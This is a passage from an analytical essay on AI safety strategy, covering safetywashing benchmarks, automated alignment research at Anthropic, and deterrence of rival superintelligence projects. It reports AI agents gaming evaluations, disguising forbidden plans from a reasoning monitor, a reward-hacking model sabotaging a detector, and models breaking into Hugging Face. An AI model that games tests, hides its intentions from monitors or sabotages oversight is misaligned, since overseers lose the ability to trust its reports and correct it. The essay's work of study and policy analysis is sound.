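It may be more useful to find out about *b* first. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, imagines a regulator who must decide how a company divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers before knowing how safety research works. Gan tries 13 possibilities. In the ten without spillover, choosing without this knowledge raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points. When there may be spillover, the worst mistake raises that chance by 5.9 points in one of the main cases. Finding out beforehand whether spillover exists removes that whole increase, but finding out whether safety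 research is unproductive removes none of it.

In Gan's model, safety research with spillover delays progress less, so customers lose less and the regulator can allow more safety research. Someone worried about a narrow prototype window would count that faster progress as a harm. The result is a good reason to measure spillover, but it doesn't show how much harm spillover does.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the best-known attempt to separate safety from capability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, such as school mathematics and medical questions, and used a standard statistical technique to reduce each model's results to one capability score, which captured about 70 per cent of the variation. Then they checked whether models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on various safety tests. A correlation of 100 per cent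 means the two rankings are the same, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

| Safety test | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises what people consider right and wrong | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 79% |
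| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats people alike whatever their age, sex or race | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. Several of the safety tests were therefore hard to tell apart from capability tests. The list of safety tests includes QuALITY and GPQA because researchers used them in experiments on how people could supervise an AI that knows more than they do.

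Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when ordinary gains in capability are presented as progress on safety. They criticise Google DeepMind for reporting one bias test as a measure of safety, although its results correlated 77 per cent with capability and its creators intended it only as a point of comparison. They also found it hard to guess in advance which tests would correlate with capability. For example, more capable models were better at recognising wrongdoing but also more inclined to flatter the user.

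A high correlation shows that scores tend to rise anyway as models improve, so a safety team that works on them may be wasting its time. It doesn't show that the team's method makes models more capable, so these figures don't measure the ratio for any particular piece of research. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, a common measure of how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with plain accuracy across different models, but it may work well for comparing methods on a single model. They also concede that a low correlation doesn't make a test good.

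Later work makes the correlations look less stable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. An apparent trade-off between two of the tests was strong among seven models but had disappeared once 18 were included. In made-up situations that tempted models to blackmail someone or leak secrets, more knowledgeable models behaved worse, with a correlation of −44 per cent, but the correlation shrank to −16 per cent when the team extended the comparison to 40 models. Ren and colleagues had only 26 chat models, so a different selection might have changed some of their figures noticeably.

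Wang and colleagues also found ways to score well on safety tests without being safe. One test asks a model to judge whether an agent's past behaviour was dangerous. A program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models on the test's main measure. Another test gives a model harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe, which rewards incompetence. Most of this work was exploratory, with one run per model, so its exact figures deserve some caution too.

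Researchers could estimate *a* and *b* for a new method by applying it to one model and comparing safety and capability before and after, as Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested. This is feasible and would catch the crudest cases of safetywashing, but it would miss most of the method's effects once it is used outside the laboratory.

### The relative progress problem

In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) describe those later effects. They call it a "relative progress problem" when alignment work advances capability more than it advances safeguards, and they suggest four ways this could happen.

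The most obvious way safety research can lead to stronger AI is commercial. As happened with RLHF, the research makes a system more useful, and sales of that system pay for a stronger one. Developers can also use the better systems in their own research. Testing one model before and after applying a technique would not reveal either effect.

Alignment research can also produce ideas that help people design stronger systems. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained network do, is meant to help detect deception. But one group that found a way for models to handle longer texts wrote that its work "would not have been possible" without inspiration from interpretability. Guest and colleagues doubt that this happens often enough to matter much, since so many people already work directly on improving capability.

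Researchers may also spend money meant for safety on capability research. The two need much the same computers and skills, and people can disagree in good faith about whether a project is safety or capability research. A large fund with a vague purpose is the easiest to misuse. Warnings about powerful AI may also encourage people to build it. Guest and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all began partly because their founders worried about the risks.

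Guest and colleagues advise governments and charities to fund the work that companies neglect. Companies have strong reasons to make their systems useful, but weaker reasons to prevent disasters that would mostly harm other people, and progress on prevention is harder to see. Public money therefore probably buys more safety, with less spillover, when it funds research such as anomaly detection or model organisms (AI models with deliberately planted faults). Guest and colleagues would also ask applicants to explain why their project reduces risk in particular, and have critics challenge the explanation.

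This seems sensible, though it gets harder as the budget grows, because once the best projects have enough money, the next ones will have worse ratios, and at some point more spending does more harm than good. Some people think that safety research will be much easier later, when researchers know what dangerous systems look like and have better AI to help them. If so, the ratio matters less now. Guest and colleagues reply that it will still matter at some point. Judging by the model, that point would be inside the prototype window, where the required ratio is stricter.

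### Can safety have a negative cost?

Some alignment researchers think the worry about spillover is backwards. Their argument starts from the alignment tax, which LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines as the extra cost of making sure an AI is aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. The cost can be money, time, computing power or lost performance. On this definition, the best case is a tax of zero, because then nobody has a reason to use an unaligned system.

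*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that the tax can be less than zero, because some methods make a system both safer and more capable. Its main example is RLHF, but it also cites rewarding a model for each good step in its reasoning instead of only for the right answer. The ideal method would remove the danger and improve performance so much that every company would have to use it to stay competitive.

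The essay reports a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70 per cent disagreed that people should avoid alignment research with "some probability" of advancing capability, and about 65 per cent disagreed that alignment and capability are mutually exclusive goals. Both statements are so extreme that even someone who worries a great deal about spillover could reject them, so we can't learn much from these results.

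The argument about competition is better. In the simple model, *a* counts as progress whether or not anyone uses it, but companies may not use a method that lowers performance by a third. A method worth using for its performance gains alone will spread to careless developers, who need it most. So a method with more spillover may sometimes produce more actual safety than one with less.

A negative tax is still spillover, seen from the buyer's side. It shows that alignment work makes today's systems more useful, but it doesn't show that a safe superintelligence would be easier to build than a dangerous one, which matters far more for a controlling AI. Developers can also often keep the profitable part of a method and drop the rest. Guest and colleagues recount how OpenAI trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible before training it to be harmless. When a tester of the helpful version posed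 as an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and gave their names.

AE Studio, a company that does alignment research itself, makes a similar case for the benefits in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*. It compares alignment with the design of the F-16 fighter, which military leaders at first dismissed as naive. The comparison may well persuade investors that safety can improve performance, but it leaves out a risk that the F-16 didn't pose, which is that a better AI could be harder to control.

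### Who will use the results?

Whether a method helps more than it harms depends on who uses it. A careful developer might use a tool for reading a model's internals to catch the model lying, while a hurried one might use it to find faults faster and release the product sooner. Similarly, an obedient AI helps with whatever its user wants, which may include building a less obedient AI.

Faster AI progress isn't always bad. If computers keep improving while AI research stands still, a later breakthrough could suddenly produce a much more powerful system, leaving less time to study the stages in between. So to judge whether their work is good, researchers have to guess who will use it and how, rather than just classify it as "safety" or "capability". Such guesses are unreliable, and it's tempting for researchers to make them in their own favour, especially if their employer sells the resulting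 product.

One remedy is selective publication. Guest and colleagues suggest that researchers might share some dual-use findings only with people working on safeguards for powerful AI. By 2023, AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had both expressed some intention to help with such sharing.

When findings are kept secret, fewer people can check them or build on them, so Guest and colleagues think secrecy will often be the wrong choice. The simple model gives a rough idea of when it would be worthwhile. Suppose the project keeps its findings from outsiders and never builds a dangerous system itself. Outsiders then still need ten years to reach the point of catastrophe, and the project needs an effort of only 12.5 instead of 16.7. But if the loss of outside help reduces *a* from 0.8 to below 0.6, the project needs more effort than if it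 had published everything. On these invented numbers, secrecy is worthwhile only if it reduces the project's safety progress by less than a quarter.

Researchers can decide separately whether to publish each result. They could publish a test that shows when a model is dangerous but hold back a training method that would make the model stronger. The decision is hardest for findings that careful developers need urgently and reckless ones would find just as useful. It might be best to share these only with a small group of trusted readers, provided that the group includes somebody willing to say when a method doesn't work.

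## Does handing safety research to AI systems avoid the problem?

Even well-chosen safety research takes time, and few people do it. Some developers hope to overcome both limits with automated safety research, in which AI systems do most of the alignment work. They would build an AI that is good at this work, check that they can trust it, and have it work out how to align a stronger AI. The stronger AI could then help align the next one, and so on up to a superintelligence. People would have to align only the first AI without such help, which should be much easier than aligning a superintelligence.

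OpenAI set up a team in July 2023 to automate safety research. It hoped to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability within four years, and promised the work a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. The team broke up in May 2024, and Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, moved to Anthropic. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 paper he co-wrote there with Wen, Qiu and others, again makes the case for automating safety research. It argues that a shortage of people is holding alignment back, because there are far more promising ideas than researchers to pursue them.

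### The same skills

An AI that can do alignment research can probably do capability research too, because both involve reading papers, devising methods, writing code, training models and working out why results fell short. RLHF was a single method that turned out to be useful for both. An automated researcher is a more serious case because it can keep producing new methods for either purpose.

Anthropic's experiments show its models improving at both. Each time the company releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The original code left a lot of room for improvement,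 so the result doesn't mean that real training is now 52 times as fast.

That same April, Anthropic published an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which Claude agents worked on the alignment problem of how a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

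The simple model of a safety project racing against outsiders makes it easier to see what automation changes. Suppose AI multiplies the project's effort by *m* and the outsiders' progress by *k*. The project now finishes in time only if:

*mx*(*aC* − *bS*) > *krS*

If AI speeds up both sides equally, *m* and *k* cancel and the project is no better off, though everything happens sooner. With the earlier numbers, the project needed an effort of about 16.7. If AI makes outsiders twice as fast but the project only one and a half times as fast, the project needs about 22. If those speedups are reversed, it needs 12.5.

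### Anthropic's automated researchers

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an agent that could repair faults such as flattery and political bias in a model with little human help. In a much larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), teams of agents tried to fix ten common faults, one at a time, in small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

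Four agents began by surveying what people had already tried. Then five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent chose a method, wrote a short paper about it, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, and received scores on three to five safety tests. It then posted the result where the other agents could see it and started again. The agent could not revise its paper after seeing the scores, so it couldn't make up an explanation to fit them.

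Chen and colleagues also tried to ensure that good scores reflected real improvement. They barred the agents from copying a stronger model's behaviour or training on the test questions, and had a separate copy of Claude check the agents' code for violations. They disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. A method also scored zero overall if it failed to improve the model's result on any one of the tests.

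The table shows how much of the distance between the original model's score and a perfect score the winning method closed.

| Fault | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it privately knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document it is reading | 79% |
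| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information when it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret action to gain a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
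| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Abandons the truth to agree with the user | 26% |

For every fault, the agents' leading method also improved the score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods usually still worked when an automated auditor called Petri tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

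For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to propose a method and produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a person $150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

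The contest favoured the agents, and Chen and colleagues don't claim it was fair. The people submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents tried about 150 methods per fault and kept the best. Even if 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the luckiest would score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The size of the agents' lead also depends on which results are compared. In its summary of the deception results, Anthropic compares the agents' average over several runs, 85 per cent, with the average of six human proposals, 20 per cent. Claude's best method was only about a fifth better than the best human proposal.

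The agents mostly refined ideas people had already published. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own less flattering answers, a known technique. When Chen and colleagues accepted only novel methods, Petri's results got much better for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. The study is therefore good evidence that AI can improve known fixes for known problems, but much weaker evidence that it could find the new ideas that a superintelligence might require.

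One experiment came closer to the full plan. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align a version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its usual alignment training. In about 60 hours it tried over 50 sets of training data, and the best closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than the model it was aligning, scoring 156 to Opus 4.8's 158 on a common capability index. It was also trying to improve its results on the same kind of audit that produced the final score. Nobody checked whether the better behaviour would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how the models that cheated at programming in Anthropic's earlier experiment had learned to behave badly.

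### How much AI development do AI systems already do?

Anthropic reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's products and systems in May 2026. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic warns that this overstates the gain in productivity. By October, EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) had reported that Claude was rated “Lead” for 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work as a whole, and that none of the work was rated fully autonomous. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

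People still mostly choose what to work on. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn and had its models suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 per cent of the time.

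Outsiders have begun to check such claims. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk from automated research was very low. It thought Anthropic's evidence was too weak to support this conclusion, but agreed with it because METR's own tests and other evidence suggested that the model, Opus 4.6, couldn't do research in key areas.

By November, METR had reason to think that AI progress at Anthropic had sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data and staff. It estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration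 to AI.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning properly. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish says the details were commercially sensitive and that including them in the safety assessment might have shown others how to develop AI faster.

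Anthropic's staff perceive a much larger effect than METR measured. In informal October polls, users of the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, but they needn't contradict its estimate. If AI made 55 per cent of a company's work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole company would be only twice as fast. People often slow the work down. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for someone to respond.

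A doubled pace is also different from self-sustaining acceleration, in which each improvement in AI makes the next one arrive sooner even without more people or computing power. Suppose a better model speeds up research by half. If the next improvement requires twice as much work, it will take a third longer than the last one, and the acceleration will fade. If it requires only 1.2 times as much work, it will take 20 per cent less time, and the one after that may come sooner still. In July METR discussed a new economic model of whether this feedback could be strong enough to sustain acceleration. One year of faster progress can't show whether it is, because the speedup might be a single jump caused by the arrival of useful agents.

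It might also be the beginning of something larger. METR saw no important bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though with little confidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi thinks that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. He points out that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Self-sustaining acceleration hasn't been shown, but there is less reason to rely on its being far off than there was in May.

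### Which kind of research gains more?

METR's estimate is a rough guide to *k*, at least for one company, but there is no equivalent for *m*. Whether automation helps one kind of research more than the other seems to depend mostly on how easily people can check the results, how much computing power the experiments need, and who assigns the work.

Results are probably easier to check in capability research than in safety research. An agent can try hundreds of ideas if a test quickly shows which ones worked, and capability researchers usually have such a test. Chen and colleagues chose their ten faults because tests for them already existed. They had no test for faults that nobody has noticed, or for ones too rare to show up in an experiment. When they let the agents optimise a single safety test, the improvement didn't generalise, so even an existing test may be a poor guide. Capability researchers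 have some of the same trouble, because a model can do well on benchmarks without being much more useful. METR warns that its own figure may overstate real progress for this reason.

The need for computing power might favour safety research, at least for now. Testing a remedy for deception in a small model took half an hour on one chip, whereas training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of chips. Anthropic expects computing power to limit the pace if AI ever fully automates its own development. In that case, safety experiments that need little computing power might speed up more than large training runs. But capability researchers also test ideas on small models, as in Anthropic's speed test. And some dangerous behaviour may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so experiments on it would take days too. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than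 capability once the easy faults are gone.

The owner of the agents decides how many of them work on safety. Fortune reported in 2024 that OpenAI's safety team never received the computing power the company had promised. Anthropic's headline figures don't separate safety from other work. A company that believes it is in a race will be tempted to assign its best agents to capability, and safety may get what is left. This is the easiest of the three to change, because a company can decide to allocate its agents differently and a government could require it to. To enforce such a requirement, an inspector would still have to judge whether a project to make training more reliable was really about safety.

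### Speeding up only what alignment needs

Perhaps developers could improve only the abilities that alignment researchers need most. Greenblatt and Julian Stastny have proposed something like this. They want AI to become able to do all safety research earlier relative to more dangerous milestones, while speeding up general progress as little as possible.

The usual candidates are conceptual and philosophical reasoning, which means thinking well about questions whose answers nobody can look up. Alignment raises many such questions, such as what an AI should do if its users' instructions conflict with what they would want after thinking for longer. Another candidate is strategic judgement. Wei Dai, who has written about AI safety for many years, suggests that an AI with good judgement might recognise that improving itself was too dangerous and help people arrange a pause. He adds that a misaligned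 AI could use the same judgement to take over.

The main objection is that the abilities needed for safety research are also bottlenecks for capability research. AI systems are already very good at running experiments that someone else has designed, but according to Anthropic, they are still worse than people at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. These are largely matters of judgement without a clear answer. Teaching an AI to reason well about such questions for alignment research might remove the main thing that keeps people in charge of AI development.

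It is also hard to improve one kind of reasoning without improving others. In 2022 researchers found that language models did much better on many kinds of problem when told to think step by step. This technique only changed the prompt, and it could have made a model more careful at philosophy. Companies later trained models to reason at length, which greatly improved their mathematics and programming.

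Supporters can reply that AI companies already spend billions on capability, so a few safety researchers will hardly advance it further. But they also say that conceptual reasoning is neglected and would be easy to improve. If they are right, and if better conceptual reasoning also helps capability, a small team might advance capability quite a lot. Better reasoning also doesn't make an AI more honest, and an AI that reasons well but can't be trusted is not much help with alignment.

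Researchers could settle part of this by training a model on philosophical problems and checking whether it also gets better at AI research. If it doesn't, selective acceleration would look much more promising. Until then, working directly on honesty seems a safer choice, because an automated researcher will have to be honest anyway.

### Can people trust the results?

The plan looks circular. We want the AI's help because we don't know how to make sure an AI is trustworthy, but accepting its help requires trusting it. It might make honest mistakes that nobody can spot. It might also produce a method that secretly makes its successor loyal to it instead of to us. Sabotage is plausible, since the reward-hacking model in Anthropic's experiment tried to weaken a program for detecting models like itself.

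The best reply is that people can check some results without trusting whoever produced them. The Safeguarded AI programme hopes to do this with proofs, and Chen and colleagues did it with experiments. Their agents submitted a trained model, and a separate program tested it on questions the agents couldn't access, so the agents' opinions of their own methods didn't affect the result.

A monitor that read the agents' reasoning found 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents built training data that imitated the test or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three for its fault, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal bad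 intentions in its reasoning, but concedes that future models may not.

This kind of checking works for results that people can test or prove. If an automated researcher recommends a way to train a superintelligence, people can test the method on weaker systems, but the gap between safe tests and the first dangerous system remains. Chen and colleagues deliberately left out such questions. They cite a 2026 paper in which Bowkis and others argue that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks where flawed human judgement lets mistakes through.

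There may also be too much for people to check. The agents in the August study produced far more methods than a person could rerun, and Anthropic has found that reviewing code is now a bottleneck. Other AI systems could do the checking, preferably weaker ones that people have known for longer, but people would have to trust those systems too. Groups of agents may also behave worse than their members. Anthropic found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than agents working alone.

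Errors could also accumulate. If each generation of AI had a 95 per cent chance of aligning its successor, and nobody corrected the failures, the chance of ten successes in a row would be about 60 per cent. Independent checks at every step would improve those odds, provided people were willing to stop when a check failed.

Unlike a controlling AI, an automated researcher can work in a closed laboratory and hand over its results, so its makers don't have to give it any power over the outside world. Whether that makes it safe depends on how capable it has to be. The plan avoids the most dangerous prototypes if today's models are good enough. But if aligning a superintelligence requires a researcher much better than any human, that researcher is itself a dangerous prototype that knows a great deal about how to build AI.

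### Why automation may need restraint

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks that automated safety research and restraint on capability each depend on the other. The tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* starts from the fact that safety research takes time. Automated researchers need less time than people do, but their speed doesn't help if the next, more dangerous AI arrives before they finish. In the simple model, a halt makes *r* zero, so how much AI would have sped up the outsiders no longer matters.

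He also thinks a halt without automation would probably be too short, because better algorithms would gradually undermine any limit on computing power. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years if the leader stopped, and one with a hundredth could catch up in about four and a half. Progress might slow during a halt, or automated research might speed it up. He expects a large group of countries could hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years, but doubts they could do so for decades.

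Human researchers may not achieve enough in the few years that a halt might last. Yudkowsky and Soares would use a halt to make people more intelligent so that they could solve alignment, but Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on biological brains. Automated researchers could get much more done before the halt broke down.

They would also make each year of delay more valuable. But during a delay, people go on dying of things that a safe superintelligence might cure, and civilization remains exposed to other disasters. Carlsmith puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1 per cent a year, and an average person's risk of death at 0.75 per cent a year. On these rough figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks the first years of delay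 would easily achieve this, but that further years might not keep doing so for decades. A halt should therefore not continue automatically until somebody has a perfect proof of safety.

So he prefers rules that apply at each new level of capability to a single long pause. Developers would study their current systems, show that the next step was safe enough, and then take it. The rules would have to give safety researchers enough computing power and access to sufficiently capable models. Some plans for an international project would also give safety researchers access to AI systems of expert ability.

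This answers people who would stop all AI research and work out the rest later, but it makes the restraint harder to enforce. An inspector who found thousands of AI agents running training experiments would know that a complete ban had been broken. Carlsmith's rules would allow some laboratories to run such experiments, so the inspector would have to find out what the agents were trying to improve.

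## How would rivals respond to one party preparing a controlling AI?

A foreign government that relies on spies and satellites may have to guess what a group of AI agents is trying to improve, whereas an inspector could ask to see more. If the government guesses wrong, it could lose its independence.

Suppose the United States builds a controlling AI that does exactly what its makers intend. The AI would have to find and stop dangerous AI projects everywhere, including any that the Chinese army is guarding. An AI that could do this against China's will could probably disable many of China's other defences. China's security would then depend on whoever gave the AI instructions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who say a superintelligence would have "the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". Few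 governments would want a rival to own one, whatever its purpose.

Promises of peaceful intent wouldn't reassure rivals much. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia would take no comfort from such a promise by the United States. Delaney writes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that it is hard to think of anything the United States could do before it had a controlling AI that would bind it afterwards, when international pressure no longer worked on it. He adds that Washington might decide that crushing China wasn't worth it. But China would then be relying on American self-interest.

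Rivals might be wrong to expect that a superintelligence could disarm them. Delaney thinks dozens of nuclear warheads might survive an attempt to disable them all. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also notes that decisive dominance would require reducing the harm from retaliation to a tolerable level, which is technically very demanding. If a controlling AI can't protect its makers from retaliation, they can't safely use it to close a nuclear power's laboratories without that power's consent, so they need the advantage that rivals fear in order to police unwilling nuclear powers.

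### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argues that states would threaten to sabotage any AI project that looked likely to give a rival lasting dominance, and that the threat might stop the rival from trying. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

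A rival state might begin by spying and secretly interfering with training, then move on to open cyberattacks, and only later bomb data centres or attack other targets. Each step would give the other side a chance to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja say states can already do much of this. Frontier AI relies on a fragile chip supply chain and on data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, and most laboratories have poor security.

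MAIM is partly a prediction and partly a policy proposal. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to discuss which projects they would attack, keep data centres away from cities, and accept inspections, so that the threats are less likely to end in war.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why a race to advanced AI might be less stable than a nuclear standoff. In its nuclear example, a state considers a first strike that would win it a prize worth *V*. The strike disarms the enemy with probability *π*. If it fails, retaliation costs the attacker *D*, and the attempt costs *I* either way. The strike is worthwhile only if:

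*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*

If *π* is 10 per cent, *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, the prize has to be worth more than 910. Both sides wait because waiting is safe as long as both can retaliate. This doesn't hold in the AI race, because a rival that succeeds dominates, and if it loses control of its AI, everyone suffers. The loser can't retaliate afterwards, so MAIM relies on attacking the project before it succeeds, as the United States has done with Iran's nuclear programme.

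### Would the threat work?

A state can deter a rival's AI project only if it can detect the project, recognise when it becomes dangerous, and act against it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, divides these requirements into seven conditions and concludes that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is unlikely to be effective or stable.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge in their MAIM proposal. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that developers might spread training over many sites or hide it underground. Even if outsiders could see the buildings, they might not know what the AI could do. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat of attack will persuade rivals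 to accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't detect without inspections.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies will spy on rival projects anyway. This is a good answer for detecting large data centres but a weaker one for learning what happens inside them. Managers at OpenAI failed to understand the warning signs before the company's models broke into Hugging Face, and a foreign spy would usually know less than they did.

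It's also unclear when a rival should attack. Hendrycks suggests the point when thousands of AIs are doing AI research entirely by themselves, which he calls an "intelligence recursion". MIRI objects that this is very late, and that a developer could approach it in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. For example, a rival who knew that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development still wouldn't know whether to attack at 40 per cent or at 90.

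Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections leave months or years between a recursion and superintelligence. They also think a vague threat can still work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could lead to a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. But everyone would notice if the grid went down, whereas governments could argue for months about how much research an AI was doing.

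Under the proposed line, a project preparing a controlling AI would also face a difficulty if it fully automated its safety research, perhaps to make that AI safer, because the work might look to rivals like the recursion they had threatened to attack.

Sabotage might not stop a project either. MIRI points out that developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm designed to destroy Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In war games that MIRI describes, sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, add that a state would be about as badly off giving up a project as losing it to sabotage, so it may as well carry on.

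Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is useful even if a rival carries on, because the rival has to spend money on protection and may choose less alarming methods. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a rival's project, but slowing a project achieves less than deterring it.

The saboteur also has to be willing to risk a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the American government said it might answer a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts that states would act in time. North Korea bet correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it from building nuclear weapons. The threat of sabotage works only if each side believes it, and *Against racing to AGI* warns that there may always be someone "who doesn't get the word".

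Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Together, these give about a 25 per cent chance that all three would happen. They are one person's guesses, and he concedes that they affect one another. A project has to worry about attacks even if its government would not back down, and on the same figures the chance of attacks that cause such a delay is 42 per cent.

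An attack could undermine trust in a controlling AI as well as delay it. Delaney suggests that China might plant hidden faults in an American model, or claim to have done so. Either could be enough to stop the United States from trusting the model. The makers of a controlling AI couldn't responsibly switch it on until they had ruled out such faults.

### A national project or a world of sabotage?

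*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. One is an American national project, in which the government takes over or directs the country's most advanced AI work, races to build systems far better than human experts, and uses its military advantage to control AI elsewhere. In another, states hold one another back by threatening sabotage. The table gives the paper's danger ratings.

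| Response | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Threatened sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Private development, lightly regulated | High | High | Medium | Medium |
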